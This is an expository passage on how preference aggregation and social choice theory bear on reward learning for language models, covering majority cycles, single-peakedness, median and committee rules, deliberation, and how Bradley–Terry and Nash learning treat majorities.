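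This is a good reason to count only cycles that exceed some margin. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines a cycle with margin δ as one in which every winner's share is at least ½ + δ. If we set the threshold at 55 per cent, the three-rater cycle counts only when the gaps are at least about 1.35 times as large as in the original construction.

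Halpern and colleagues explain that language models' output often clusters around a few kinds of answer, with many paraphrases and small stylistic variations of each. A sample of 100 responses might consist of five different answers, each in 20 versions. It would contain 161,700 triples of responses, but only ten combinations of three different answers. If all the majorities between different answers are clear, small changes of wording do not affect them, and developers only need to check one triple from each combination. Cycles could still occur among versions of the same answer, but the choice between those versions would matter little to the raters.

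A model that gives only a few distinct answers is therefore less prone to cycles than the infinite number of possible texts suggests. This reply is weaker when developers generate varied responses on purpose, as in Community Alignment.

Which responses count as near-copies also depends on the reward model. If the model gives two responses the same embedding, it must also give them the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the reward model's error, beyond the unavoidable uncertainty in raters' choices, splits exactly into two parts: the information lost when different responses are treated as the same, and the failure of any single score to reproduce the preferences that the embeddings still capture.

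They illustrate this with a cycle of two-to-one majorities, like the one in the headache example. An embedding that merges two of the responses hides the cycle, but the model must then predict an even split between those two. The cycle reappears if the embedding separates all three.

Dong and colleagues also tested their theory on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, human judgements of model responses, and synthetic data. As the embedding became more detailed, the loss from merging fell and the disagreement with a single score rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These results do not establish that majorities cycled in the real datasets, because the measure of disagreement counts any departure from the Bradley–Terry percentages, including departures that leave the majority transitive. The researchers had built a source of cycles into the synthetic data.

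Merging responses can also create a cycle where none existed. Suppose all raters agree on the order of nine responses, which we number from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the reward model merges them into three groups:

- Group A: 2, 4 and 9
- Group B: 1, 6 and 8
- Group C: 3, 5 and 7

A random response from A beats a random response from B in five of the nine possible pairs. B beats C, and C beats A, at the same rate. If a reward model treats each group as a single response, its data contain a majority cycle even though the raters agree completely. Merging is safe only when the responses in each group are close in quality, as true near-copies are.

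Near-copies can still matter for methods that use majorities directly. If raters consistently notice a tiny improvement, the better version can win by a wide margin even though nobody cares much about the difference. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which choose a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Adding a near-copy can change the mixture, however close the copy is to the original. A long chain of small changes can also lead far from the starting point, as in McKelvey's theorem.

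### Each prompt on its own

For a majority cycle to occur, raters need to disagree along at least two dimensions about the same prompt. The opinion surveys and the Community Alignment results are consistent with raters disagreeing along only one dimension on each prompt, with that dimension changing from prompt to prompt. In that case, there would be no majority cycles.

Dai and Fleisig's model allows this even though each rater's weights are fixed. Features that are the same in every response to a prompt don't affect how raters rank those responses. For example, a rater's views on immigration don't matter when every response is about boiling an egg. The construction would then have to rely on features that do vary.

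This reply runs into difficulty because some attributes vary on almost every prompt. Any answer can be longer, more formal or more cautious. A question about rent control may divide raters by politics and by how much detail they want. If preferences about detail match political views, the raters can still be ordered along a single line. If they don't, a majority preference between two responses is sure to stay out of a cycle only when their political differences outweigh the effect of detail, or when one response is clearly better. Two answers with the same political slant but different lengths and tones can still be part of a cycle.

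Raters have less to disagree about when a prompt is factual. If every rater prefers every correct answer to every incorrect one, no majority cycle can contain both kinds, because somewhere in the cycle a majority would have to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. A cycle may still occur among the correct answers, for example over length or tone, but even a poor choice among them gives the user the right information.

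The argument is stronger when a user asks for advice. An answer to someone wondering whether to leave a secure job could be encouraging or cautious, short or long, and focused on money or on family. Raters may consider all of these answers competent and still have several unrelated reasons to prefer one to another.

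## Choosing the question so that the restriction holds

Developers can ask raters narrower questions instead of having them compare whole answers. Replies to questions such as how strict a model should be, or whether an answer should cite sources, are more likely to fit a restriction. Developers can also let raters discuss a question before answering it. Both methods give power to whoever writes the questions.

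### Asking for a setting and taking the median

Developers could ask each rater how willing a model should be to help with risky requests, on a scale from 0 (refuse whenever in doubt) to 10 (refuse only what is illegal), and adopt the median answer. Elkind and colleagues would expect raters' preferences over a numerical quantity like this to be single-peaked. If they are, the median setting never loses a majority vote and no rater can gain by exaggerating.

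Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Naming a number for a setting is natural enough, but getting a number that is informative and usable is harder, because users read the model's texts and don't see its settings.

If the median is 5, someone has to decide how the model responds at that setting when a user asks how to open a filing cabinet without the key. Suppose it gives the general explanation from the earlier example. The rater who considers such explanations evasive will then like 5 less than either 0 or 10, so this rater's preferences over the settings have a valley. The developers won't discover this, because they asked only for each rater's favourite setting.

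Using a single setting for many prompts can also create valleys in a rater's preferences. Suppose a rater wants the model to be strict about medicines and relaxed about locks, and values three settings as follows.

| Setting | Medicines | Locks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The rater's preferences are single-peaked on each topic, but their total satisfaction across topics is lower at 5 than on either side. This cannot happen if, on each topic, every further step away from a rater's favourite setting reduces their satisfaction by at least as much as the step before. Developers could instead ask raters for a separate setting on each topic, but they would then have to decide where one topic ends and another begins.

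The median also leaves most of the text undecided. Many different answers are equally strict, and majorities of raters may cycle over their length, tone or content. Developers also cannot assume that changing the setting changes only strictness, since Chang and colleagues found that models that change one attribute of a text often change others too.

The numbers developers print on the scale have little effect on the result, at least if raters know what they want, because the median depends only on the order of the points. Developers can affect the result much more by choosing what the scale measures. In the headache example, each of the three responses was one rater's favourite, so the median is whichever response the chosen scale puts in the middle.

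| What the scale measures | Order of the responses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of medical advice | C (refusal), A (two sentences), B (full page) | A |
| Caution | A, B, C | B |
| Length, if the refusal takes three sentences | A, C, B | C |

All three scales are reasonable, and each produces a different winner from the same raters. The raters' majority preferences over the responses still form a cycle, but the developers' data no longer contain any evidence of it.

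### Judging one feature at a time

Another method is to ask about each feature of a response separately. Conitzer and colleagues mention training methods that already use separate judgements of attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The theory is simplest for features that a response either has or lacks.

A rater's preferences are separable if the other features of a response don't affect whether the rater wants a given feature. A rater with separable preferences who wants sources in a bare answer also wants them in an answer that already has examples and a warning.

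When preferences are separable, developers can use voting by committees. For each feature, they list the groups of raters whose support is enough to include it. Each rater then names their favourite combination of features. The response includes a feature exactly when the raters whose favourite combinations contain it form one of the groups listed for that feature. Majority voting on each feature is one example. Developers could also set different thresholds for different features, such as including a warning if at least a tenth of the raters want one, but a joke only if at least nine tenths do.

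No rater can gain by misreporting under such a rule, as long as extra support never causes a feature to lose. A rater's vote on sources affects only whether the response includes sources, and a rater who wants sources wants them whatever else the response contains. *Aggregation* gives a stronger result, which Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in 1991. If preferences are separable and every combination of features must be possible, voting by committees is the only kind of rule that no individual can manipulate.

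The textbook also notes that these rules can choose an outcome even when everyone prefers another. Suppose a response can include sources, examples and a warning. Each of three raters values a different feature at +3 and the other two at −1 each.

| | Sources | Examples | Warning | All three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
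| Rater 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 | 0 |

Two of the three raters reject each feature, so the response has none of them. Yet all three would prefer a response with every feature. The same happens if each rater stands for a group, as long as each group contains less than half of all raters.

Majority preferences over whole responses also cycle in this example. Raters prefer no features to sources alone, sources alone to sources with examples, and sources with examples to no features, each by two to one. Majority preferences over whole responses can cycle even though a vote on a single feature can't, since that vote has only two possible outcomes.

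Feature-by-feature majority voting finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. If a response differs from the voting result on some feature, a majority prefers the same response with that feature changed to match the result, so the original response is not a Condorcet winner. The voting result is therefore the only possible Condorcet winner. In the example, that result loses unanimously to the response with every feature, so there is no Condorcet winner.

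If everyone would rather have both of two features than neither, majority votes cannot reject both. Any two majorities share at least one rater, and a rater who dislikes both features would rather have neither. With three features, there may be no rater who belongs to all three rejecting majorities.

Raters could escape the bad result by trading votes. If raters 1 and 2 each voted for the other's favourite feature as well as their own, the response would have sources and examples. Both would get +2, while rater 3 would get −2. So the rule prevents manipulation by individuals, but not by groups. Adding up the raters' values instead would include every feature, since each totals +1, but a single rater could then gain by exaggerating. If rater 2 falsely reported a value of −10 for sources, they would be left out, and rater 2 would be better off.

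The developers decide what counts as a feature, and in this example that determines the result. All three raters say yes if they are asked about "supporting material", explained as sources, examples and a warning together, but the majority says no to each when asked about them separately. The developers also decide how much support each feature needs. If a third of the raters were enough, the response would include all three features. When raters score attributes on a scale, the developers must also decide how much each attribute counts towards the total.

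Preferences are often not separable. *Aggregation* points out that a very helpful response might unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so raters cannot judge the two independently. Similarly, a rater who wants a warning only when the response gives instructions has no single answer to "Should the response include a warning?"

Similar problems arise when people vote on the written principles that a model uses to judge responses, as in constitutional AI. Conitzer and colleagues warn that combining people's judgements can produce logically inconsistent conclusions.

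| Principle | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a lock works if asked | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| When explaining how a lock works, say how to open it without a key | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If asked how a lock works, say how to open it without a key | Yes | No | No | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but a model cannot follow the majority on all three principles. Someone has to decide which principle takes priority and, as Conitzer and colleagues observe, who contributes to the list.

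### Letting raters talk first

Narrowing the question doesn't change raters' preferences, but discussion may. The best evidence on the effects of discussion comes from Deliberative Polls. The organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the original questions again.

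In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine of these polls, held in the United States, Australia and Britain. In each poll, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options per issue, and the nine polls covered thirteen issues in total. For each issue, they looked for the line on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings and compared that share before and after the weekend.

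| Issue | Options | Minimum share for strict rankings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 51.5% | 80.3% |
| Electricity policy, one Texas utility | 4 | 33% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| Electricity goals, another Texas utility | 5 | 13% | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Passenger flights at New Haven's airport | 3 | 67% | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 67% | 82.8% | 77.6% |
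| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

The British figures are below the minimum because some participants ranked options as equal.

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average across the thirteen issues. It rose by 14 points on the seven that had received little public attention and by 12 points on the three of moderate prominence. On the three most prominent issues (the last three in the table), it hardly changed on average. List and colleagues had expected this, because people have often discussed prominent issues before the poll.

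Across the thirteen issues, agreement on a favourite fell slightly on average, so participants didn't simply come to favour the same option. In one Texas poll, 72 per cent of those who named a favourite policy chose the same one at first, but only 35 per cent agreed on the most popular policy afterwards. The share with single-peaked rankings still rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the share of participants with single-peaked rankings rose by 15 points among those who knew more about the issue at the end of the weekend and by 5 points among the rest. Learning could have caused this difference, but the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and better-informed people may differ in other ways.

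An experiment in New Haven is better evidence that discussion itself mattered. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. For tax revenue, most or all of the increase in each half came while that half was discussing it.

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so these results do not show that deliberation removes majority cycles. List and colleagues argue that deliberation would make cycles less likely, and their simulation and Niemi's both support this.

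The organisers' choice of options may also have helped. The largest increase was on tax revenue, where the four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing. List and colleagues consider this one of the two issues whose options had the most natural order. Options that differ by degree are easier to place on a shared line. The choice of options also determines which views people can express. The British poll asked participants to rank three possible changes to the monarchy, so nobody could rank leaving it unchanged first.

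Most raters have probably thought little about how a model should phrase a refusal, so discussion might help them as much as it helped people rank Texas electricity policies. But participants in a Deliberative Poll spend a weekend on one or two issues, and PRISM contains thousands of conversations, so raters would have to discuss general policies, which developers would then turn into text. A model trained on feedback from raters who have deliberated might also suit them better than it suits users who haven't.

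### Agreement on what the issue is

List and colleagues think that deliberation can work through meta-agreement, which is agreement on what an issue is about rather than on what to do. For example, people discussing energy might come to see the issue as a choice between low cost and a clean environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. Finally, each participant picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how close they are to it on the line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean.

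Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this requires far more agreement than it seems to. Participants have to mean the same thing by "clean" and agree on the facts about each fuel. They also have to treat the two values as opposites, so that ranking the fuels from cheapest to most expensive also ranks them from dirtiest to cleanest. Many political disputes are about such meanings and facts.

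Even this much agreement may not produce single-peaked preferences. In the earlier example of three responses scored for accuracy and friendliness, all raters could agree on the scores and see the issue as a choice between the two qualities. A rater who adds the two scores would still rank the middle response last.

Ottonelli and Porello object that the theory treats people whose rankings don't fit the agreed line as irrational. The rater who adds the scores has made no mistake, and neither has the filing-cabinet rater who dislikes evasive answers. Ottonelli and Porello also think that meta-agreement leaves less room for different world views than its defenders claim. Two raters may both want a model to be "respectful", for example, but one may mean that it should defer to the user and the other that it should tell the user unwelcome truths. Making them adopt one meaning would hide their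 disagreement, and whoever leads the discussion may strongly influence which meaning they adopt.

These objections apply to the explanation for the increase, not to the measurement itself. List and colleagues did not measure whether participants agreed on what the issue was, and they acknowledge that people could reach single-peaked rankings by copying politicians they identify with. They take the larger increase among better-informed participants as evidence that copying doesn't fully explain the result.

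### Simulated discussions and speaking order

Computer simulations suggest that discussion can also make group preferences less coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members announce their rankings of three options in turn. After each announcement, the others may move towards the speaker's ranking, depending on how much weight they give the speaker. Members can rank options as equal, so the researchers tested for single-plateaued preferences, a version of single-peakedness that allows several adjacent options to tie for favourite.

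Discussion tended to bring groups closer to this condition. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Neither result depended on whether the members reached meta-agreement.

Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, used a similar model to study speaking order. They measured whose initial ranking was closest to the group's final majority ranking, allowing ties. In groups of 26 or more, it was the first speaker's in about 36 per cent of simulations, compared with about 8 per cent for a member who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. Groups in which the first speaker had more influence also tended to move closer to single-plateaued preferences. Some of the structure that discussion creates in preferences may therefore come from people following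 the first speaker, which gives power to whoever sets the speaking order. However, the simulated members start with random rankings and exchange no facts or arguments, so the model leaves out the learning that List and colleagues consider important.

In a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) built a model in which people also revise their beliefs about where candidates stand on each policy. He calibrated it with data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment. In this model, discussion reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to being single-peaked. He also proved that, under various conditions, participants can gain by misstating their views during a discussion. The median rule would not prevent this, because it guards against misstatement only in the reports that raters make at the end.

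### Discussion through an AI mediator

AI mediators could make discussion practical for larger groups of raters. Two 2026 papers, *Habermolt* and *Agora*, describe research on the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group might agree on. *Habermolt* reports that the machine received better ratings than human mediators in a large British study. According to *Agora*, participants often found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more impartial.

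These ratings do not show whether discussion made majority cycles less likely. A group can like a compromise statement while its members' rankings of the original options still cycle. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants to rank the same options before and after a mediated discussion, as in the Deliberative Polls.

*Deliberation via Matching* (2025) studies a different use of discussion, in theory only. Voters deliberate in small groups, and a voting rule then chooses a winner from the counts for each pair of options. The deliberation is meant to improve the rule's choice, and this does not require majorities to be transitive.

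A mediator that drafts the statements also controls which options people can consider. *Agora* notes concerns that summarising public opinion with language models could introduce bias and concentrate the power to interpret what people said. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an extreme case, a simulation in which AI agents represent lawmakers. The agents state their positions once and never see one another's statements directly. In each of five rounds, a language model proposes several summaries of their positions, the agents rate the summaries, and the model uses the ratings to draft the next set.

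A developer who ran such a process with human raters would choose the mediator and its instructions. Raters could reject a summary, but they could not vote for one that the mediator never wrote. If majority preferences cycled over the possible summaries and each round compared a new summary with the last winner, the order of the summaries could determine the result. Letting raters add their own summaries would reduce the mediator's control over the options, but not over their order.

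## What a transitive majority would change in reward training

If a developer found raters whose majority preferences never cycled, some reward function would match the majority on every pair of responses, but standard training might not find it. Even with single-peaked preferences over three responses, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank the Condorcet winner second.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

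Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, their average win rate against the other responses. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair drawn equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score independently of the others. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a best fit exists.

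Halpern and colleagues, who trace the main step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, give a short proof for the case without a penalty:

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in one response's score leaves the training loss unchanged. Calculus turns this into an equation, which says that the average win rate the model predicts for the response equals its average win rate in the data. That average is its Borda score.
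2. If we hold the fitted scores fixed and count a response as tying with itself, the same formula gives every response's predicted win rate, and this rate rises with the response's own score.
3. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The fit reproduces each response's average result, but it can get individual pairs wrong.

### Five raters and three lengths

Suppose five raters compare answers of 200 words (a), 400 words (b) and 800 words (c). Three rank them a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. These rankings are single-peaked when the answers are ordered by length. The majority prefers a to each of the others by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers b to c, so the majority ranking is a, b, c.

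With two points for a first place and one for a second, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2. Training therefore gives b the highest reward. Solving the equations from the proof shows which pairs the fit gets wrong.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

Response b beats c unanimously, while a beats c only narrowly. These results make b look much stronger than a, and this outweighs a's narrow win over b.

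A Condorcet winner may not have the highest Borda score, but its score is always above average, because it wins more than half of its comparisons and the average response wins exactly half. If the raters' percentages fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the Condorcet winner gets the highest reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Ranking by Borda score also gives raters a reason to lie, even when their true preferences are single-peaked. If two of the three raters who prefer response a falsely report the ranking a, c, b, then a keeps its 6 points, b (the 400-word answer) drops to 5 and c rises to 4, so a wins. Under the median rule, a would have won without any lying.

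### The other responses in the comparison

The fit also depends on which responses the developers compare. Suppose they add a 100-word answer (d). The three raters who favour a rank the responses a, d, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a, d. The preferences are still single-peaked on length, and every rater still ranks a and b in the same order as before.

| Responses compared | Points for a | Points for b | Higher reward |
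|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 2 | a |
| a, b, c | 6 | 7 | b |
| a, b, c, d | 11 | 9 | a |

Adding a longer answer raises b above a, and adding a shorter one reverses this. The majority prefers a to b by 3 to 2 in both cases.

The rewards also depend on how often the developers draw each response. If they draw both responses in a comparison independently from a, b and c, b gets a higher reward than a whenever c makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Paraphrases of c count towards that fifth, so a language model that often writes long answers can shift the reward towards b even if the raters stay the same.

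Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the raters' individual choices produces a ranking that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so developers who use this method lose one of the main benefits of restricted preferences.

### Training on majority verdicts

One remedy is to replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. In the example, the data would record that a always beats b and c, and b always beats c. Halpern and colleagues explain that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. They report that many prominent projects already reduce their labels to majority votes, treating the minority's answers as noise.

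If the majority is transitive, scores that decrease down the majority ranking match every label, and widening the gaps between them improves the fit. So if training penalizes large scores only slightly or not at all, it ranks the responses as the majority does, regardless of how often the developers draw each one, and adding c or d no longer affects the order of a and b. If the majority cycles, no scores match all the labels, and the order can again depend on which responses the developers drew.

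The method needs several raters for every pair. If 60 per cent of the population prefers a to b, only 68 per cent of random five-rater groups will have a majority for a. Developers would need about 65 raters per pair to raise that to 95 per cent. The verdicts also don't record the size of each majority, so a lead of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous preference.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and others that standard training does follow the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with only one label per pair, the "majority" in the data is one person's opinion. In the five-rater example, if the developers chose a rater at random for each of the three pairs, all three labels would match the true majorities only 36 per cent of the time.

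### Nash learning

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict how likely a rater is to prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score. They then train two language models against each other, each to write responses that raters would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing how it responds.

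Liu and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner and no two responses tie, the only equilibrium is to give that response every time. A model that always gives the Condorcet winner beats any opponent that sometimes gives something else. In the five-rater example, a model that always answered with a would beat one that always answered with b, by 60 to 40.

Nash learning requires less than a transitive majority, because a cycle among responses other than the Condorcet winner doesn't matter. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is a random mixture of at least three responses. In the headache example, it gives each response a third of the time.

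Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 simulated comparisons from raters with the same pattern of preferences as in the five-rater example. After standard training, the model nearly always named the colour in b's position, while after training with a self-play method closely related to Nash learning, it nearly always named the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed the third colour, standard training also led the model to name the majority's favourite. With cyclic preferences, the model settled on one arbitrary colour under standard training but named each colour about a third of the time under self-play. The experiment confirms the theory in a simple case, but it used one prompt, one-word answers and simulated raters.

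The guarantee for Nash learning is also exact only as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues' result assumes this limit, but developers usually train with a penalty. Suppose a model can give only a or b, raters prefer a by 60 to 40, and the starting model gives b nine times as often as a. In the regularised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, a becomes the more common answer only if the penalty's weight is below about 0.046. With a larger weight, the trained model still mostly gives b, even though most raters prefer a.

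### Reward models with limited flexibility

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can be scored independently, but a reward model applies the same parameters to every response, so changing one score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study the simplest case, in which a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can then rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. Many similar training losses have the same problem.

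Their proof uses three pairs of similar responses. The following numbers give one such case.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Suppose 60 per cent of raters give the features weights of 1 and 4, and so rank the responses A1, A2, B1, B2, C2, C1. The other 40 per cent give them weights of −1 and 0, and rank them C2, C1, B2, B1, A2, A1. Everyone prefers C2 to C1, but the best Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, which put C1 above C2. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between responses in different pairs (A, B and C), and the weights that best fit those comparisons favour feature 1, of which C2 has slightly less.

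Restricting preferences does not prevent this failure. The rankings in this example are single-peaked on the line A1, A2, B1, B2, C2, C1. They are also single-crossing, since there are only two. The majority ranking is the larger group's ranking, and the reward model could have reproduced it with weights of 1 and 4.

Ge and colleagues show that training on majority verdicts returns the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. Sometimes no set of weights can, even if each rater's own ranking comes from such weights. They prove that any rule that uses only the winner of each majority comparison must then sometimes go against a unanimous preference. Their alternative considers only rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It puts first the response with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking, then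 fills each later place the same way.

Single-crossing preferences avoid this difficulty when the number of raters is odd, because the majority ranking is then the same as the middle rater's. Any weights that produce the middle rater's ranking therefore produce the majority ranking, so training on majority verdicts will find that ranking. Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee this, because the majority ranking may not match any rater's.

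In practice, reward models are usually more flexible than weighted sums, because developers often train the features as well as the weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown unanimity also fails for richer classes of reward model.

### Whether the majority should prevail

Developers who can make training follow the majority still have to decide whether to do so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, so developers cannot avoid choosing one.

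There is a good case for b in the five-rater example because it is everyone's first or second choice, while a is the last choice of two raters. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Critics reply that the Borda rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The case for b also depends on including c in the comparison, since b gets its extra points from beating c.

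The choice matters more when the same people lose every time. If the same three raters form the majority on every prompt, a model that follows the majority always gives them their favourite and the other two their last choice. This can happen even when every majority ranking is transitive.

The Borda rule doesn't reliably protect minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of these students prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This hurts the minority much more than it helps the majority. When raters compare only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, and the raters' choices may not show how much each of them stands to lose.

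*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that compromises do not necessarily make people happier on average. It assumes that each rater chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a number β that measures how consistently raters choose what they value more. In the worst case, for large β, the best possible average value is at least about β times what standard training achieves, but only about β/2 times what Nash learning achieves. If the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, the worst case for standard training can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. Even a high average is compatible with a minority that always loses.

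Removing cycles can leave some raters worse off. Liu and colleagues see the random mixtures in Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, and these mixtures occur only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the headache example, where the majority cycles, each rater's favourite appears a third of the time. In the five-rater example, the majority is transitive, so the model always gives answer a, which two of the five raters like least.
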